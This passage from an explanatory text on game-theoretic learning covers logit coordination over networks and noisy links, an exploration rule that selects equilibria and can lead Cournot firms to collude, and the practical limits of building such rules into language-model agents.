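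At a fixed level of noise, a designer may want to know how sharply agents must follow payoffs to coordinate reliably. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, answered this for logit agents who add up their payoffs from K partners each. Suppose that all N agents should be using the risk-dominant action together for at least a share 1 − δ of an unlimited run. In the file-format game, their theorem says that the smallest β that achieves this is at most

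(2/K) × ln[q / (1 − q)], where q = (1 − δ)^(1/N).

The proof shows that perfect coordination is at least as likely as it would be if the agents chose independently, each choosing correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βK/2)). For 100 agents and a target of 95%, the formula gives:

| Partners per agent | β that is sure to be enough |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 99 (everyone) | 0.15 |

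These values can be much higher than necessary. In the earlier triangle of three agents, β = 1 was enough to keep the agents in convention 2 for 94% of the time, but the formula gives 3.9. Having more partners lowers the bound partly because each agent adds up its payoffs across partners, which widens the payoff gap between its choices. If agents averaged their payoffs instead, the bound for 100 agents would be about 15 for any number of partners.

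Wang and colleagues also proved that adding any link raises the long-run share of the risk-dominant convention, which in the file-format game is the one with the lower payoff. They proved that in large populations an even spread of links raises this share the most. But far-reaching links can also make a population that starts in the other convention take longer to switch, so the best network for the long run may be a poor choice for a group that runs for a month.

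*Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies logit agents choosing between two equally good names when each message about a partner's choice may be flipped or lost. If an agent averages over many messages before choosing, the Gibbs formula still holds, but β is multiplied by 1 − 2p when a share p of messages is flipped, or by 1 − p when a share p is lost. Both names remain equally likely in the long run, but agreement becomes harder to sustain. If 10% of messages are flipped, the β that a large mixed population needs to form a majority rises from 2 to 2.5.

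When an agent acts on a single message from each partner, the process is generally no longer reversible, and the adjusted Gibbs formula is a good approximation only when β is low. With one partner and 10% of messages flipped, even an agent with unlimited β makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, because it trusts the flipped messages. In simulations with 100 agents on four kinds of network, five to ten messages per partner gave most of the benefit of averaging over very many.

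The same averaging applies to the file-format game, where the conventions are not equally good. If 10% of messages are flipped, an agent's perceived loss from leaving convention 1 falls from 2 to 1.5, and its perceived loss from leaving convention 2 falls from 3 to 2.5. Convention 2 is still selected. If 40% are flipped, the perceived loss from leaving convention 1 is zero, so agents no longer have a reason to keep to it.

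### Explore less when doing well

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, designed a rule for games in which the situation changes as agents play and agents care about future payoffs. Each agent holds a belief about what the others do in every situation. Learning proceeds in long stretches of play called epochs:

1. During an epoch, every agent keeps to one policy, which is close to a best response to its belief.
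2. At the end of the epoch, each agent may test whether what it observed fits its belief. Whether it runs the test is random, with a fixed probability.
3. If the belief fails the test, the agent draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the agent usually keeps it but still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V). Here ξ is a small number, V is the total payoff the agent expects, with later payoffs counting for less, and f is an increasing function that the designer chooses.
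4. Each agent adopts a policy close to a best response to its current belief.

Agents who expect to do well therefore explore less. Wang and Wu proved that as ξ goes to zero, the stochastically stable states are those in which all beliefs fit and the lowest f(V) among the agents is as high as possible. These states are approximately equilibria.

The agent with the lowest f(V) is the most likely to explore, so that f(V) determines how hard a state is to leave. Once this agent explores, its new policy can make everyone else's beliefs fail. All agents then draw new beliefs and can reach any other equilibrium without further unlikely events. The equilibria therefore differ in how hard they are to leave but not in the resistance to entering them, which is the reverse of Pradelski and Young's design.

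If f(V) equals an agent's payoff per round in the file-format game, the resistance is about 4 for leaving convention 1 and about 3 for leaving convention 2, so the learning rule selects convention 1.

The function f also affects who benefits when agents want different things. In the earlier example of three contracts between tenants and landowners, the tenant and the landowner receive 5 and 60 under A, 12 and 20 under B, and 36 and 1 under C. The lowest payoffs under A, B and C are 5, 12 and 1, so the rule selects B if both sides use the same f. If the designer divides the landowners' payoffs by ten inside f, the landowners explore more at any given payoff. The lowest values become 5, 2 and 0.1, so the rule selects A, the contract that pays landowners the most.

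### Why the rule leads firms to collude

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs, produce only whole units, and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output.

| Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (competitive equilibrium) | 4 | 16 |
| 3 (collusion) | 6 | 18 |

A firm that produces 4 while the other produces 3 earns 20, so collusion is not an equilibrium if the firms meet only once. It can become one if they meet repeatedly and remember recent output. In the policy Wang and Wu use in their proof, firms collude until they see a deviation, produce the competitive amount for a fixed number of periods, then return to collusion. A cheating firm in the example gains 2 once and loses 2 in each period of punishment.

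- **Recall:** One period of punishment is not enough to make cheating unprofitable, but two can be. The firms must therefore remember at least two periods to use this policy.
- **Patience:** Let δ be the value of next period's profit relative to this period's. Cheating does not pay if 2δ + 2δ² is greater than 2, which requires δ to be above about 0.62.
- **Monitoring:** Firms must see output accurately enough to recognize a deviation. False alarms must also be rare, because each one starts a punishment that lowers everyone's profit.

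Producing 4 in every period remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, but firms that earn 16 explore more often than firms that earn 18, so the competitive outcome is easier to leave. If recall is long enough, the firms are patient enough and monitoring is accurate enough, suitable learning parameters make every stochastically stable outcome collusive, with the lowest profit above the lowest profit in the competitive equilibrium. If the firms have identical costs and the competitive equilibrium is symmetric, their profits can come as close as desired to the most they could earn by all producing the same amount, which in the example is the full monopoly profit. Longer recall never lowers the lowest profit that the firms expect under their beliefs.

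The same preference for high payoffs leads agents to the better file format and firms to a higher price, even though the rule does not require firms to maximize joint profit. Customers in the example pay 6 instead of 4, but only the players' payoffs enter the rule, so customers' losses do not make anyone explore.

### Can language-model agents use these rules?

None of the experiments with language-model agents described so far used such a rule, so Wang and Wu's theorem is not evidence that pricing agents built on language models will collude. Pradelski and Young did not claim that their rule describes how people behave, and they argued that it does not need to when an engineer can build it into the agents.

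A developer could implement such a learning rule in the software around a language model. A program could record payoffs, decide when to experiment and tell the model which format to use. The theorems would then apply to the program, provided that every agent in the population runs it. This condition is hard to meet on an open network, where agents from other developers may follow different rules.

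The waiting times are a more serious obstacle, and Pradelski and Young leave open whether more frequent experiments would make selection fast enough. Their rule also never settles permanently, since it only guarantees a good equilibrium most of the time. Menon and Baras (2013), in *Convergence Guarantees for a Decentralized Algorithm Achieving Pareto Optimality*, addressed the lack of convergence guarantees for Marden and colleagues' rule.

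In Wang and Wu's design, a suitable f can make agents with low payoffs explore often, but they still have to find beliefs that fit. If each of two firms can produce between 0 and 6 units and remembers two periods, there are 2,451 possible histories, including those at the start of play. Even if a belief specified just one output for each history, a belief drawn uniformly at random would match the other firm's policy with probability of about 1 in 10²⁰⁷¹. A designer would need a much better way to propose new beliefs. Wang and Wu note that the number of states limits their method, and that agents need a model of the game and must start and end their epochs together.

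In the file-format game, a developer who controls every agent and knows the payoffs can skip the learning and make format 1 the default. Because these learning rules are slow, they are worth using only when nobody knows in advance which outcome is best, as on the wind farm, and when the group is small enough or runs long enough to find it.
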